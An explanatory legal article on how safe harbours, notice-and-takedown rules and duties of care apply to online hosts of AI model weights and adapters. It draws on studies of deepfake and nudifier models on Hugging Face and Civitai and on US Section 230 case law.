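# The liability of online hosts for AI models: how safe harbours, takedown rules and duties of care apply to weights and adapters

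## What is a model host, and how does the law usually treat hosts?

A model host is an online service that stores artificial intelligence models for the users who upload them and lets other people download them. Hugging Face and Civitai are the best known. Much of the law that governs these services predates them. Between 1996 and 2000, legislators in the United States and the European Union wrote rules for companies that carried other people's messages, web pages and songs. They reasoned that a company that did not write the material, and often had never looked at it, should not be liable for every item as its author would be. Those rules and later ones from the United Kingdom, Australia and elsewhere differ considerably in how they treat hosts. How they apply to AI models is much less settled. A model is a file that can perform tasks, and any harm it causes usually occurs on a stranger's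 computer after the download.

### Weights, adapters and the sites that store them

An AI model is essentially a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Software trains the model by repeatedly running the calculation on examples, measuring how far the result is from the desired one, and changing the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The final numbers are the *model weights*, and they fit in an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file can run the model with free software and without asking permission. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the most-liked model on the first page of Hugging Face's *Models* listing in late October 2026, has about 28 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 56 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to about 14 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle.

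An *adapter* is a small add-on file that changes what a larger model produces, for instance by teaching it one face or one character. The most common kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For example, one layer of an image model might be a table *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. LoRA training leaves *W* unchanged and learns two smaller tables, *B* with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product *BA* is the same size as *W*, and the adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The adapter file holds only *A* and *B*, which is 16,000 numbers, or under 2% of the million. Hobbyists can therefore make adapters cheaply and share them easily. To use an adapter, the person who downloads it must already have the larger model, which usually comes from somebody else.

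Hugging Face hosts models of every sort, and its own counter showed 3,192,960 of them in late October. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports the company's autumn figures, which include about two million new repositories (folders for models, datasets or applications) in the first ten months of 2026 and more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories. More than 18 million people use the site, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post in which the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia announced its purchase for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department has since begun asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's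 $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

No staff could examine three million models one by one, and few people ever download most of them. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's summer figures, reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. An obscure file reaches few people, but that doesn't settle the question of liability, because a single user can hurt a private person with an adapter that imitates them.

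Civitai has a narrower focus, image generation. *CivitAI*, an entry in the university wiki CTPwiki, compares it to an art-sharing site and Hugging Face to a repository for programmers. Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, call it the most active platform for sharing open-source text-to-image models. They studied over 230,000 models and more than 40 million user-made images from the site, though its current totals may well be higher. In April 2026 Civitai moved mature content to a separate site, according to *6 Sites Like Civitai* on the TechTactician blog.

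Besides storing files, many hosts offer *hosted inference*, which means they run the model on their own computers. A visitor types a request and receives an output without holding the weights. Hugging Face's listing has a filter for models that offer this. Civitai has charged for it in an on-site currency called Buzz, which users spend to generate images. Users could no longer buy Buzz by credit card after Civitai's payment processor cut the site off in May 2025, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. A host can see and refuse each request when it runs the model, but not when it has handed over the file, and lawyers disagree about how much that difference should matter.

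### Three families of rules

The United States gives hosts the broadest protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A host does not have to do anything to qualify, and it does not lose the immunity by ignoring a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held the company immune from a claim that it had been too slow to take down defamatory posts after their victim complained. The legal scholar Busch, in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, describes the immunity as absolute except for federal criminal law and certain claims about intellectual property and sex trafficking, but a host that helped to create the material also falls outside the section.

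Section 230 does not cover copyright, which has a conditional *safe harbour*, a rule that shields the host as long as it meets certain terms. In the United States, Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 sets those terms. The host must promptly remove an infringing file once it knows about it, generally through a notice in which the copyright owner identifies the work and the file. It must also have registered an agent to receive notices and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The uploader can send a counter-notice, after which the host may restore the file in ten to fourteen business days unless the owner goes to court. Lawyers call this procedure *notice and takedown*. A host that ignores a valid notice is not fined, but it loses the shield, and the owner may then try to sue it under ordinary copyright law, where damages can reach $150,000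 per work for wilful infringement.

The EU offers hosts a similar exemption for all kinds of illegal content. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, as Busch explains, a host escaped liability if it did not know of the illegal material, or if it removed it promptly once it did know. The Digital Services Act (DSA), fully applicable since 17 February 2024, keeps that exemption. The EU's Court of Justice limits it to neutral hosts, so a host that plays an "active role", and thereby gains knowledge of the material or control over it, is not exempt. Governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything on their sites. The Directive did not specify how notices should work, so member states wrote their own rules. Germany, for example, gave social networks 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts. The DSA sets a common procedure, and a host that fails to act promptly on a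 valid notice still loses its exemption for that item. Unlike the DMCA, the DSA also lets regulators fine a host up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act's own duties, such as the duty to provide a working channel for notices.

A *duty of care* requires a host to act before anyone complains. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users share material, if they have sufficient links to the United Kingdom. These services must assess the risk that illegal content will appear and take proportionate steps against it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to make payment firms or internet providers stop dealing with it. A host can break the law by having poor systems, even if it removes every item that anyone reports. Australia's eSafety Commissioner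 enforces similar duties. The EU has a partly similar duty for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, which must assess and reduce the wider risks that their services create.

The families overlap. A host with users in London, Paris and Chicago is subject to all of them, and Britain kept its older conditional safe harbour when it added the duty of care. Some EU rules require removal without offering the bargain. Busch gives the example of terrorist content, which a host must take down within one hour of an official order.

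### The shield and the wrong

A safe harbour exempts a host from liability but does not create liability. Busch makes this point about the E-Commerce Directive, which contained no rule of its own for when a provider is liable, and it also holds for Sections 230 and 512. Liability must come from another law, such as a copyright act, a criminal code, a privacy statute or the general law of negligence. Every dispute about a hosted file therefore raises the questions of whether anything is unlawful and whether the host is protected.

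Whether an upload is unlawful, whether a safe harbour protects the host and whether the host itself committed a wrong are separate questions. If nothing is unlawful, the safe harbour is not needed, and a complaint has no legal force however offensive the file may be. If the upload is unlawful and the host has met the safe harbour's conditions, only the uploader is liable. If the host has lost that protection, the claimant must still prove that the host committed a wrong. Under a duty of care, Ofcom can fine a service for its systems even if no victim sues, but a duty to reduce illegal content still depends on some offence that makes the content illegal.

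A host may be liable for its own wrong or for someone else's. *Primary liability* falls on the person who does the forbidden thing, such as a user who publishes a stolen photograph. *Secondary liability* falls on someone who helps, encourages or profits from another person's wrong. Claims against hosts are often secondary, and courts generally require more than proof that the host supplied a service a wrongdoer happened to use. The additional requirement varies by country and field of law, and may be knowledge, intention, or a share of the profit together with the power to stop the wrong.

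Hosts also remove many files that no court has ruled unlawful, because their terms of service allow it. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to generate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the change to pressure from payment processors and to new legislation. Users had already begun to organise an archive, and they reuploaded about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Removing a file from one host may therefore do little to stop its circulation, even if it helps that host's legal position.

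Takedown rules work best on items that are unlawful in themselves. The clearest example is a sexual image of a child. In most countries it is a crime to possess or distribute one for any purpose, so the wrong is complete once the file is uploaded, and a moderator can recognise it by looking. Other items are lawful to hold but can be used unlawfully. A model that can generate an unlawful image contains no such image for a moderator to view, and it may be hosted for years without anyone using it to make one. If someone does, that user commits the primary wrong, while the uploader has at most helped the user and the host has helped the uploader. Legislatures can make the model unlawful in itself by making it an offence to create or supply it. Until they do, the lawfulness of most models depends on other people's conduct, and most models are *dual-use*, meaning they have both lawful and harmful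 uses.

### Four files on an invented host

Four invented files illustrate these distinctions. They are stored on an invented host called Millrace, which lets anyone upload and download files and offers hosted inference for some of its more popular models.

**File A** is a general image editor that changes photographs according to typed instructions. Its uploader recommends it for removing strangers from holiday pictures, but it will also undress the people in a photograph if a user asks.

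**File B** is an adapter that somebody trained on photographs of a real private person without her consent. It makes an image model draw her face.

**File C** is an adapter that draws a cartoon character in which a studio owns the copyright.

**File D** is an adapter that its maker built to undress people in pictures. Used with an ordinary image editor, it works as a *nudifier*, a tool that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude.

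None of the four files is a picture of anybody, and each would lead a different party to complain to Millrace. The studio that objects to File C has the clearest path in the United States, because copyright comes with a notice procedure. It would still have to show that the adapter itself, and not only the drawings people make with it, infringes its rights. The woman in File B has no single body of law to rely on. She might use privacy or data protection law, rights in her likeness, or, if someone makes sexual pictures with the file, laws against non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Her consent would change the answer, but the weights don't record whether she gave it. Her situation is realistic, since *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* reports a significant number of models on Civitai that aim to mimic real individuals.

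Files A and D are the hardest pair because they can produce the same fake nude of the same victim. A law based only on what a tool can do would cover both, along with a good deal of ordinary photo-editing software. A *design-purpose test*, which asks what a tool was made or adapted for, would distinguish them. But Millrace would then have to judge the maker's purpose, often with little to go on except the file's name, its description and the sample pictures the uploader chose to post.

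## Why is a model harder to judge than a post or a video?

Notice and takedown suits weights and adapters much less well than it suits posts and videos. The procedure assumes that a complainant can identify the item, that a moderator can tell by inspecting it whether it is unlawful, that removing it ends most of the harm, and that a wrong removal does little harm. It works well for a stolen photograph. The photographer sends the host the address of the page, a moderator compares the picture with the original, and the host deletes it. Copies may survive elsewhere, but fewer people will come across them. If the moderator was wrong, the uploader can object, and the picture may be back within weeks. Posts and videos do not always fit these assumptions either, since nobody can tell from a rumour alone whether it is defamatory, and viral videos tend to come back.

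### Identifying the file

The studio that objects to File C can easily identify it in a notice by copying the address of its page. But the woman whose face File B generates may never find that file's page, because she comes across a picture, which may not show which adapter made it.

Some files barely have a page. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models and adapters from eight hosts, all with descriptions advertising something that at least one major host forbids or restricts. This definition includes plenty of lawful material. About three-quarters of the files were for sexual images of some kind, and 38% involved other people's intellectual property, often cartoon characters. The total is a lower bound because the search used 99 keywords and would have missed files with innocent names.

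Links on one archive site led to 3,820 model files in 942 folders on Hugging Face, uploaded by just 424 accounts. Four in five of these folders had no description or an empty one, and about a third held more than a hundred model files each. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who have little basis for judging a model when they can see only its file name.

A developer can also merge an adapter into a full set of weights, which leaves no separate adapter file to take down. In the notation of the earlier example, the developer adds *BA* to *W* and saves the sum. The makers of 63 models in the collection reported doing this. Wang and colleagues want hosts to share digital fingerprints of the models they ban. Shared fingerprints would catch exact copies but miss merged files, which have new fingerprints.

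### Content and tool

A moderator who opens a weights file sees only numbers. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue that AI systems are hard to judge because they can contain content and are also open-ended tools.

A model contains content when it has memorised parts of its training data. Researchers have shown that the open language model GPT-J can reproduce at least 1% of its training text. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file, and see little reason to treat its host differently from a host of the text itself if anyone can extract a copyrighted text with a simple prompt. They find the law much less clear on what they call semantic reconstruction, where a model produces something that was never in the training data in that form. It may imitate a real person's voice saying things the person never said, or assemble a biography from scattered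 facts. The host usually cannot see the training data, and may learn what a model contains only after many people have used it.

A model is a tool, so it has no fixed output to inspect. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a moderator could consider its *intended* use, its *realised* use or its *potential* use, and they liken these to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability without fault). Intended use is the easiest to judge, since the title and description often disclose it. To judge realised use, the host must find out what people do with the file on their own computers. Judging potential use takes testing and some foresight. On Millrace, intended use would separate File A from File D.

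Hosts have moved between these standards as cases came up. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right politics board, let it post over 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the online demo. Staff then blocked access completely because they could find no licence or access control that would limit the model to research. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and a model of hate speech can be used in research on detecting hate speech.

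GitHub, a site where programmers store code, treated two similar tools differently. It kept a popular face-swapping program, whose makers disclaimed any unethical use, and for a while required users to log in before downloading it. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs. Both could produce sexual fakes, but only DeepNude had no other purpose. GitHub justified the removal under a rule against obscene content, although the folders held software. Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in autumn 2023.

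### What uploaders disclose

Hosts' own rules affect how much a description reveals. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people represented, and more broadly any content published without their consent. Civitai's rules were narrower until 2025, banning suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. An uploader could therefore offer an adapter of an actress as long as the sample images showed her clothed, which *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) calls a loophole.

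By the end of 2024, Civitai listed 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters, some trained on as few as 20 photographs, and one online tutorial advertised results in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. One account had uploaded 975 of the models. Uploaders also applied the tag to people who were not widely known, including at least one woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

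Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 of the more widely used models on the two hosts by hand and identified 2,081 as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Civitai held 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not tell how many of the models produce sexual images. Only 46 of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work), while 4,998 were tagged "sexy", but uploaders had good reason to avoid the more explicit tag.

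Civitai users could also commission an adapter through "bounties", which offered the site's own currency for a file or picture made to order. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for LoRAs, and the average price across all bounties was about five or six dollars. Of the 323 requests for a real person's likeness, 289 were for women and 24 were openly sexual. Civitai's notice that only non-sexual images of real people were allowed appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58% of the sexual ones. Three requesters said they wanted a model of themselves and another said the woman pictured was his wife, but nobody on the site could check these claims.

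Later counts are hard to compare with these. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched coded terms common among makers of abusive images, but some of the terms are ordinary words, so the figure probably includes models unrelated to abuse. Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026, found 935 models of real people on eight hosts. Civitai had banned such models by then, which must explain part of the drop from the 34,439 found by Hawkins and colleagues. The rest may be due to different methods, since Hawkins and colleagues included every model with a certain tag, while Wang and colleagues used ten search terms for the whole category.

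### Running the model

If a host cannot tell what a file does by inspecting it, the host can run it. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) did this in *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Hugging Face for the European non-profit AI Forensics. They looked at Spaces, small web applications that run on Hugging Face's computers and let visitors use a model in the browser, a form of hosted inference.

On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They then used a language model to search the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produce images or video for any check on inputs or outputs. Only 3% showed evidence of a check on the output, usually a standard filter for explicit images. None checked users' prompts or the pictures they submitted.

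These gaps matter little unless the models can make such images, so the researchers tested the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model the same plain request to undress a person in a picture, and did not try to get round refusals. The picture was AI-generated to avoid involving a real person. Seven of the nine models complied.

To learn what visitors wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. They classified these with an AI model and checked a portion by hand. By this count, 73% of the requests were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person shown, who was a woman in 95% of those cases. About 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.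 Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person. The rest involved ordinary people or computer-generated figures, and the researchers could not tell how many were real.

The researchers note that their AI classifiers may have made mistakes, that the audit left out private and access-restricted Spaces, and that Hugging Face may have changed its moderation since. They draw no legal conclusions. The code review covered only checks that a Space's author had written into the code, so it would have missed a safeguard built into the model. *Unmoderated by Design* describes the 73% as a lower bound because the test Spaces were not advertised for sexual use. That is open to doubt, since people whom a mainstream chatbot has refused have a particular reason to try an unfamiliar Space, and a user who gets an error may reword the request and send it again. The researchers logged no accounts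 or addresses, to protect privacy, so the number of people behind the 1,081 requests is unknown. Even so, such requests were clearly common, and the Spaces that received them had an ordinary purpose, much like File A.

The 3% figure is the share of tools whose authors had added a check. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* misreports it as the share on which Hugging Face enforces its own policy. The audit did not measure how many Spaces the company removes.

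Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Hassan recounts both statements, which she takes from *WIRED*, in a letter of 30 July published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. She asked Delangue to explain by 20 August how Spaces were reviewed before becoming public, how many the company had found capable of making such images, how many it had removed, what exactly prevented filtering, and how a victim could notify the company. France's children's commissioner referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). In August, AI Forensics updated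 its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images, though testing an application in advance is a different task from filtering every request.

### After a removal

When a host removes a model, it stops new downloads from its own site. People who already have the file keep it, and each copy can make any number of pictures. Users who expect a removal may respond by saving more copies. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user quoted by Gorwa and Veale reported spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites.

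Civitai tightened its rules in stages. In August 2024 it banned bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. It adopted stricter content rules on 23 April 2025 and, under pressure from payment processors, banned models of real people in May. Wang and colleagues found a burst of activity on the archive site the day after the April change. Nearly four-fifths of the models the site added that month came from Civitai and are dated 24 April. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers were moving to a more tolerant site. But every model on the archive is a copy or a link from another host, so a bulk import by its operators would look the same. On Civitai, the number of new models in the study's sample barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

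Models are routinely copied between hosts, even without a ban. About 41% of the models Wang and colleagues collected were entries that one host had mirrored from another. The archive site listed 8,318 of the models, including 997 that had started on Civitai and already disappeared from it. It publishes no content policy or takedown procedure, and most of the files it lists are stored elsewhere, mainly on Hugging Face, whose policy forbids many of them.

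The roughly 5,000 models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face after the Civitai ban had arrived in the same way. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* followed up a week later, in July 2025, and found dozens of files openly made for sexual images of actresses and other celebrities. A Hugging Face spokesperson invited the journalists to report what they found. After Transformer sent links to the files, Hugging Face removed only some of them and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open.

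Firm enforcement can still keep a category of file off a site. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site meant to make photorealistic images of minors. Wang and colleagues, whose study was not limited to realistic images, placed 1,105 files across the eight hosts in their category for minors in sexual contexts. Removal also makes a file harder to find for casual users, who may lack the patience to search an archive. How much this helps a particular victim depends on whether her abuser is a casual user or already has the file.

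### When a host removes the wrong file

Wrongly deleting a post usually affects its author and some readers, but a model may also be a component of other people's work, as Alibaba's Qwen models are. If Millrace deleted File A because it can undress people in photos, everyone who uses the file for holiday pictures would lose it too.

GitHub has dealt with such mistakes. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that it remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads videos from YouTube, claiming that the program was a tool for breaking copyright protection. GitHub complied, and programmers protested. After receiving legal advice that the program did not break any such protection, GitHub restored it and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar demands, an expense few model hosts could afford.

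Hugging Face's removal of a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice is more troubling. The model was built on a voice-conversion project whose licence forbids religious and political activities, and staff cited this clause when they took the model down in 2023. The removal request is partly redacted, so it isn't clear who complained. Satire of a head of state is lawful in many countries, and GitHub apparently refused to remove similar voice models worldwide in 2021. Many AI licences restrict use, and some leave a lot to interpretation, such as whether a fake image is "realistic". Gorwa and Veale are sceptical that a host should enforce these restrictions on its own initiative.

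For these reasons hosts often prefer measures short of removal. They can switch off a model's online demo, hide it from listings, or require users to log in, accept a licence and leave contact details. Gorwa and Veale call this friction. It keeps a dual-use file available to researchers and discourages people acting on impulse, but anyone who downloads the file can share it without the restrictions. Filters on prompts and outputs work while the host runs the model, but a user who has the weights can usually delete the filters. Some hosts also discuss their rules in public. GitHub narrowed a draft policy on malicious code after security researchers objected, and Hugging Face staff debated GPT-4chan on the model's own page. Gorwa and Veale doubt that hosts could hold a public discussion about every disputed file.

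Defenders of open hosting argue that the host should not be responsible for the safeguard. According to The Next Web, they say that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for undressing people, and that a rule blaming it for its users' conduct would also blame GitHub and every cloud provider. This defence is stronger for a stored file than for a Space, where the host's own computers produce the image.

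Gorwa and Veale propose that hosts publish templates for complaints, called evidence packs. Each template would specify the evidence needed to show that a model can do a certain kind of harm, or that people have misused it elsewhere. Under EU law, a notice counts against a host only if a "diligent economic operator" could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal or factual examination. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a notice would usually qualify if its evidence needs scientific analysis. A standard form might make such evidence easier to check, and would make baseless complaints easier to reject. It would also move much of the work to the person complaining. A film studio could hire someone to test File C, whereas the woman in File B would have to find the adapter and run it, or pay someone to run it, to make pictures of herself.

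## Does Section 230 protect a host of models in the United States?

Section 230 probably shields a host from most civil suits over a model that someone else uploaded, if the host only stores the file and lets people download it. No appeals court appears to have ruled on model weights, so the answer has to be inferred from cases about phone apps, car software and classified advertisements for guns. Several states have passed laws against tools that make fake nudes, and it is unclear how far these laws can apply to a company that only stores such a tool.

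### The words of the statute

Subsection (c)(1) of *47 USCS § 230* provides that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be held to be the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Judges divide this protection into three elements. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the information must come from someone else, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

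The host has to establish all three elements. A judge can dismiss the suit at the outset only if the complaint itself shows that they are present, a rule the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, restated in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025).

Millrace, the invented host, easily meets the first element, since it runs a website that many people use. The other two are harder.

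### Software as information

A weights file is a long list of numbers, which in ordinary speech is information. The objection is that people download the file for what it can do. The appeals courts that have ruled on the same objection about software sided with the host. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a chatroom user had sent out a program that halted other people's computers, and the Third Circuit held AOL immune. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the plaintiffs had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from Apple's App Store. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, treated the app as information from another provider, but in a brief unpublished memorandum that does not bind later panels. The Second Circuit cited both rulings in *EZ Lynk* but left the question open.

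A claimant could argue that model weights are software and not the "information" that a service may carry without liability. The statute's wording gives this some support. The definitions in the U.S. Congress's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) mention providers of "software" and "enabling tools" that filter, search or translate content, which suggests that Congress could have used "software" for the protected material too. The argument is not strong, because that definition deals with who receives protection, not what they may carry. Weights are also closer to plain data than an app is, since they do nothing until other software loads them.

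### Help from the host

The second element also requires that the information come from *another* provider. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, so a host that helped make a model could lose its immunity for that model.

*EZ Lynk* is the closest precedent. The company sold a device that plugs into a car, along with a phone app and an online store of "tunes", files that reprogram the car's computer. Outside technicians wrote the tunes with free software from EZ Lynk and kept them on its servers. This closely resembles adapter hosting, where a third party writes a small file that changes how a larger system behaves, and the service stores and distributes it. Many of the tunes were "delete tunes", which disable emissions controls, and the federal government sued under the Clean Air Act, which forbids the sale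 of such "defeat devices". A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the government had not alleged that EZ Lynk created the tunes.

The Second Circuit revived the case in August 2025. It assumed for the sake of argument that the tunes were information and that the claim treated EZ Lynk as their publisher. A defendant still loses immunity if it contributed "directly and materially" to what made the content unlawful, and the court found the government's allegations sufficient on that point. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk worked with two makers of delete tunes before it launched the product, and one of them later helped run a Facebook group where drivers got support installing the files. These allegations suggested that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers. The judges added that evidence gathered later might refute the allegations.

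The law professor Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, objects that every app store works with developers to make their products compatible, so the ruling gives future plaintiffs an opening against all of them. McBrien (2025), in *Sanity Prevails*, welcomes the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and calls the company's defence an egregious attempt to stretch the statute. Goldman is right that the court's wording is loose. But the judges relied on evidence that EZ Lynk had sought out makers of the unlawful kind of file, not on its free storage or free authoring software, which most model hosts also offer in some form. Millrace would be in a similar position if it had invited the maker of File D to adapt the nudifier to its site. The court also drew on an earlier case in which a company had paid researchers to obtain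 confidential phone records. A host that paid for unlawful adapters would have trouble distinguishing its conduct from that company's, whereas Civitai's bounties came from its users.

eBay fared better in a suit over the same kind of emissions device. In 2024 a federal trial judge in New York held that eBay did not sell the products that others listed, and that its help to those sellers was not a material contribution, according to Sidley's *EPA Appeals Dismissal of Suit Against eBay*. The government asked to drop its appeal in April 2025, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Moves for Voluntary Dismissal of Its Appeal of Decision Finding that* (2025) reports, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. It is also an imperfect precedent for a model host. On eBay the listing was information, but the device travelled by post from the seller. Millrace delivers the product itself.

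### Publisher or something else

Under Section 230, a decision to leave material online is a publisher's decision, and in *Diep* the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to Apple's failure to remove an app. Plaintiffs therefore look for a duty unrelated to publishing.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a product design claim proceed despite Section 230. The parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that a Snapchat filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, encouraged reckless driving. The court allowed the claim because Snap had designed the filter and could have changed it without altering anything its users wrote. The same court later barred claims that attacked the design of publishing features, such as Grindr's tools for putting users in contact. *Lemmon* would help a victim sue the maker of a model, who has no immunity anyway. It would be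 less help against a host that only stores the file, because the alleged design flaw would usually be a failure to screen uploads, and fixing it would mean inspecting other people's material.

*Daniel v. Armslist* (2019) shows how courts treat such claims. In 2012, a man barred by court order from owning a gun bought one through Armslist, a website of classified gun advertisements, and killed his wife and two other people. His stepdaughter argued that the site's design helped illegal buyers, for instance by letting them limit searches to private sellers, who did not have to run background checks. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred the suit, because the search tools had lawful uses and the claim was essentially about publishing other people's advertisements. In a similar suit four years later, a federal appeals court ruled for Armslist under Wisconsin's ordinary negligence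 law.

The litigation over casino-style games has produced the most detailed recent test. Players sued Apple, Google and Meta over apps that sell virtual chips for simulated slot machines, on which one plaintiff estimated spending $220,000. In 2022 the trial judge held that Section 230 barred claims about promoting the apps and advising their developers, but did not bar claims about processing the payments, on which the stores take 30%. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) reached the same result on payments after applying *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit asked two questions about the duty that a plaintiff invokes:

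- Does the duty arise from the defendant's role as a publisher? The judge said no, since it would apply equally to PayPal, which publishes nothing.
- Does the duty require the defendant to monitor other people's content? Again the judge said no, because the stores could let outside firms handle the payments. Monitoring counts only if there is no other way to comply, however expensive the alternative.

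The immunity can apply if the answer to either question is yes. A ban on taking money for a nudifier would therefore be easier to enforce against a model host than a ban on storing one. But most models are free to download, so a payment rule would not affect most hosting. The casino ruling may also be overturned, as the companies' appeal was still pending in July 2026, the date of EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) in support of the players.

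Some scholars think courts have misread the statute from the start. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises an essay by Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota, who finds Section 230 deeply ambiguous. On a narrow reading, a service might still be liable for harmful material it knowingly hosts, as booksellers traditionally have been for what they knowingly sell. A complaint about File D would then count against Millrace. The court in *Zeran*, the AOL defamation case, rejected this reading in 1997, and most courts have followed that decision.

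### What the shield leaves out

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law. If a model contained child sexual abuse images, or a host knowingly helped someone make them, federal prosecutors could bring charges despite the immunity. In a 2016 case against the advertising site Backpage, the First Circuit held that victims could not use this exception in their own civil suits. State prosecutors cannot use it either, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law.

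The other large exception is for intellectual property. The woman in File B could try to use it through the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name or likeness. Courts disagree about whether the exception covers this right. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal rights, but in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) the Third Circuit allowed a newsreader to sue under Pennsylvania's publicity law over advertisements that used her photograph. Goldman notes that few other courts follow the Ninth Circuit's view. A private person may still fail, because many publicity laws require that the likeness have commercial value or that the defendant use it commercially.

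### Liability without immunity

A host with a good Section 230 defence may now have to wait longer for it to take effect. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. The court reasoned that the section provides a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Cope (2026) warns of long and costly lawsuits in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A trial judge may still certify a question for early appeal, as happened in the casino cases, but a small host cannot count on that.

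If Section 230 does not protect a host, the usual claim would be aiding and abetting, which two unanimous Supreme Court decisions have made difficult to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The Court held that the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. Knowing that terrorists were among billions of users, and failing to remove them, was not enough. The Court left room for a different result where a supplier provides its service in an unusual way, or where goods are so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group amounts to taking part.

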